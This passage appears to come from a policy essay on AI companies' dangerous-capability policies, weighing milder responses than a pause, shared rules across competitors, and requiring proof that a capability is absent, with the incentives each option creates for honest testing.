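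**A positive result could require a milder response than a pause.** In the example above, a company that would lose 9 units by pausing waited until it was 90% sure the model was dangerous before declaring a positive result. If a positive result meant offering the model only to vetted users, at a loss of 3 units, the company would declare one at 30%. Anthropic placed a similar restriction on Claude Mythos Preview. The milder response leaves more risk if the model is dangerous, so it suits uncertain results better than clear ones.

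**Competitors could face the same rule.** A pause hurts a company much less if its competitors have to pause too. Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. But if all the companies face the same loss, they may all prefer to deny that their models have the capability, and they would all benefit from weak tests. Independent testers are therefore even more necessary under a shared rule than under a voluntary one.

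**A policy could require the company to prove that the capability is absent.** Anthropic moved toward this in 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was well below a threshold. Ambiguous evidence then counts against release, which makes a problem harder to deny. But ruling out a capability has proved so hard in biology that a strict rule might block the release of nearly every leading model. That would bring back the pressure that led Anthropic to abandon its promise, unless someone outside the company decided when the proof was good enough.
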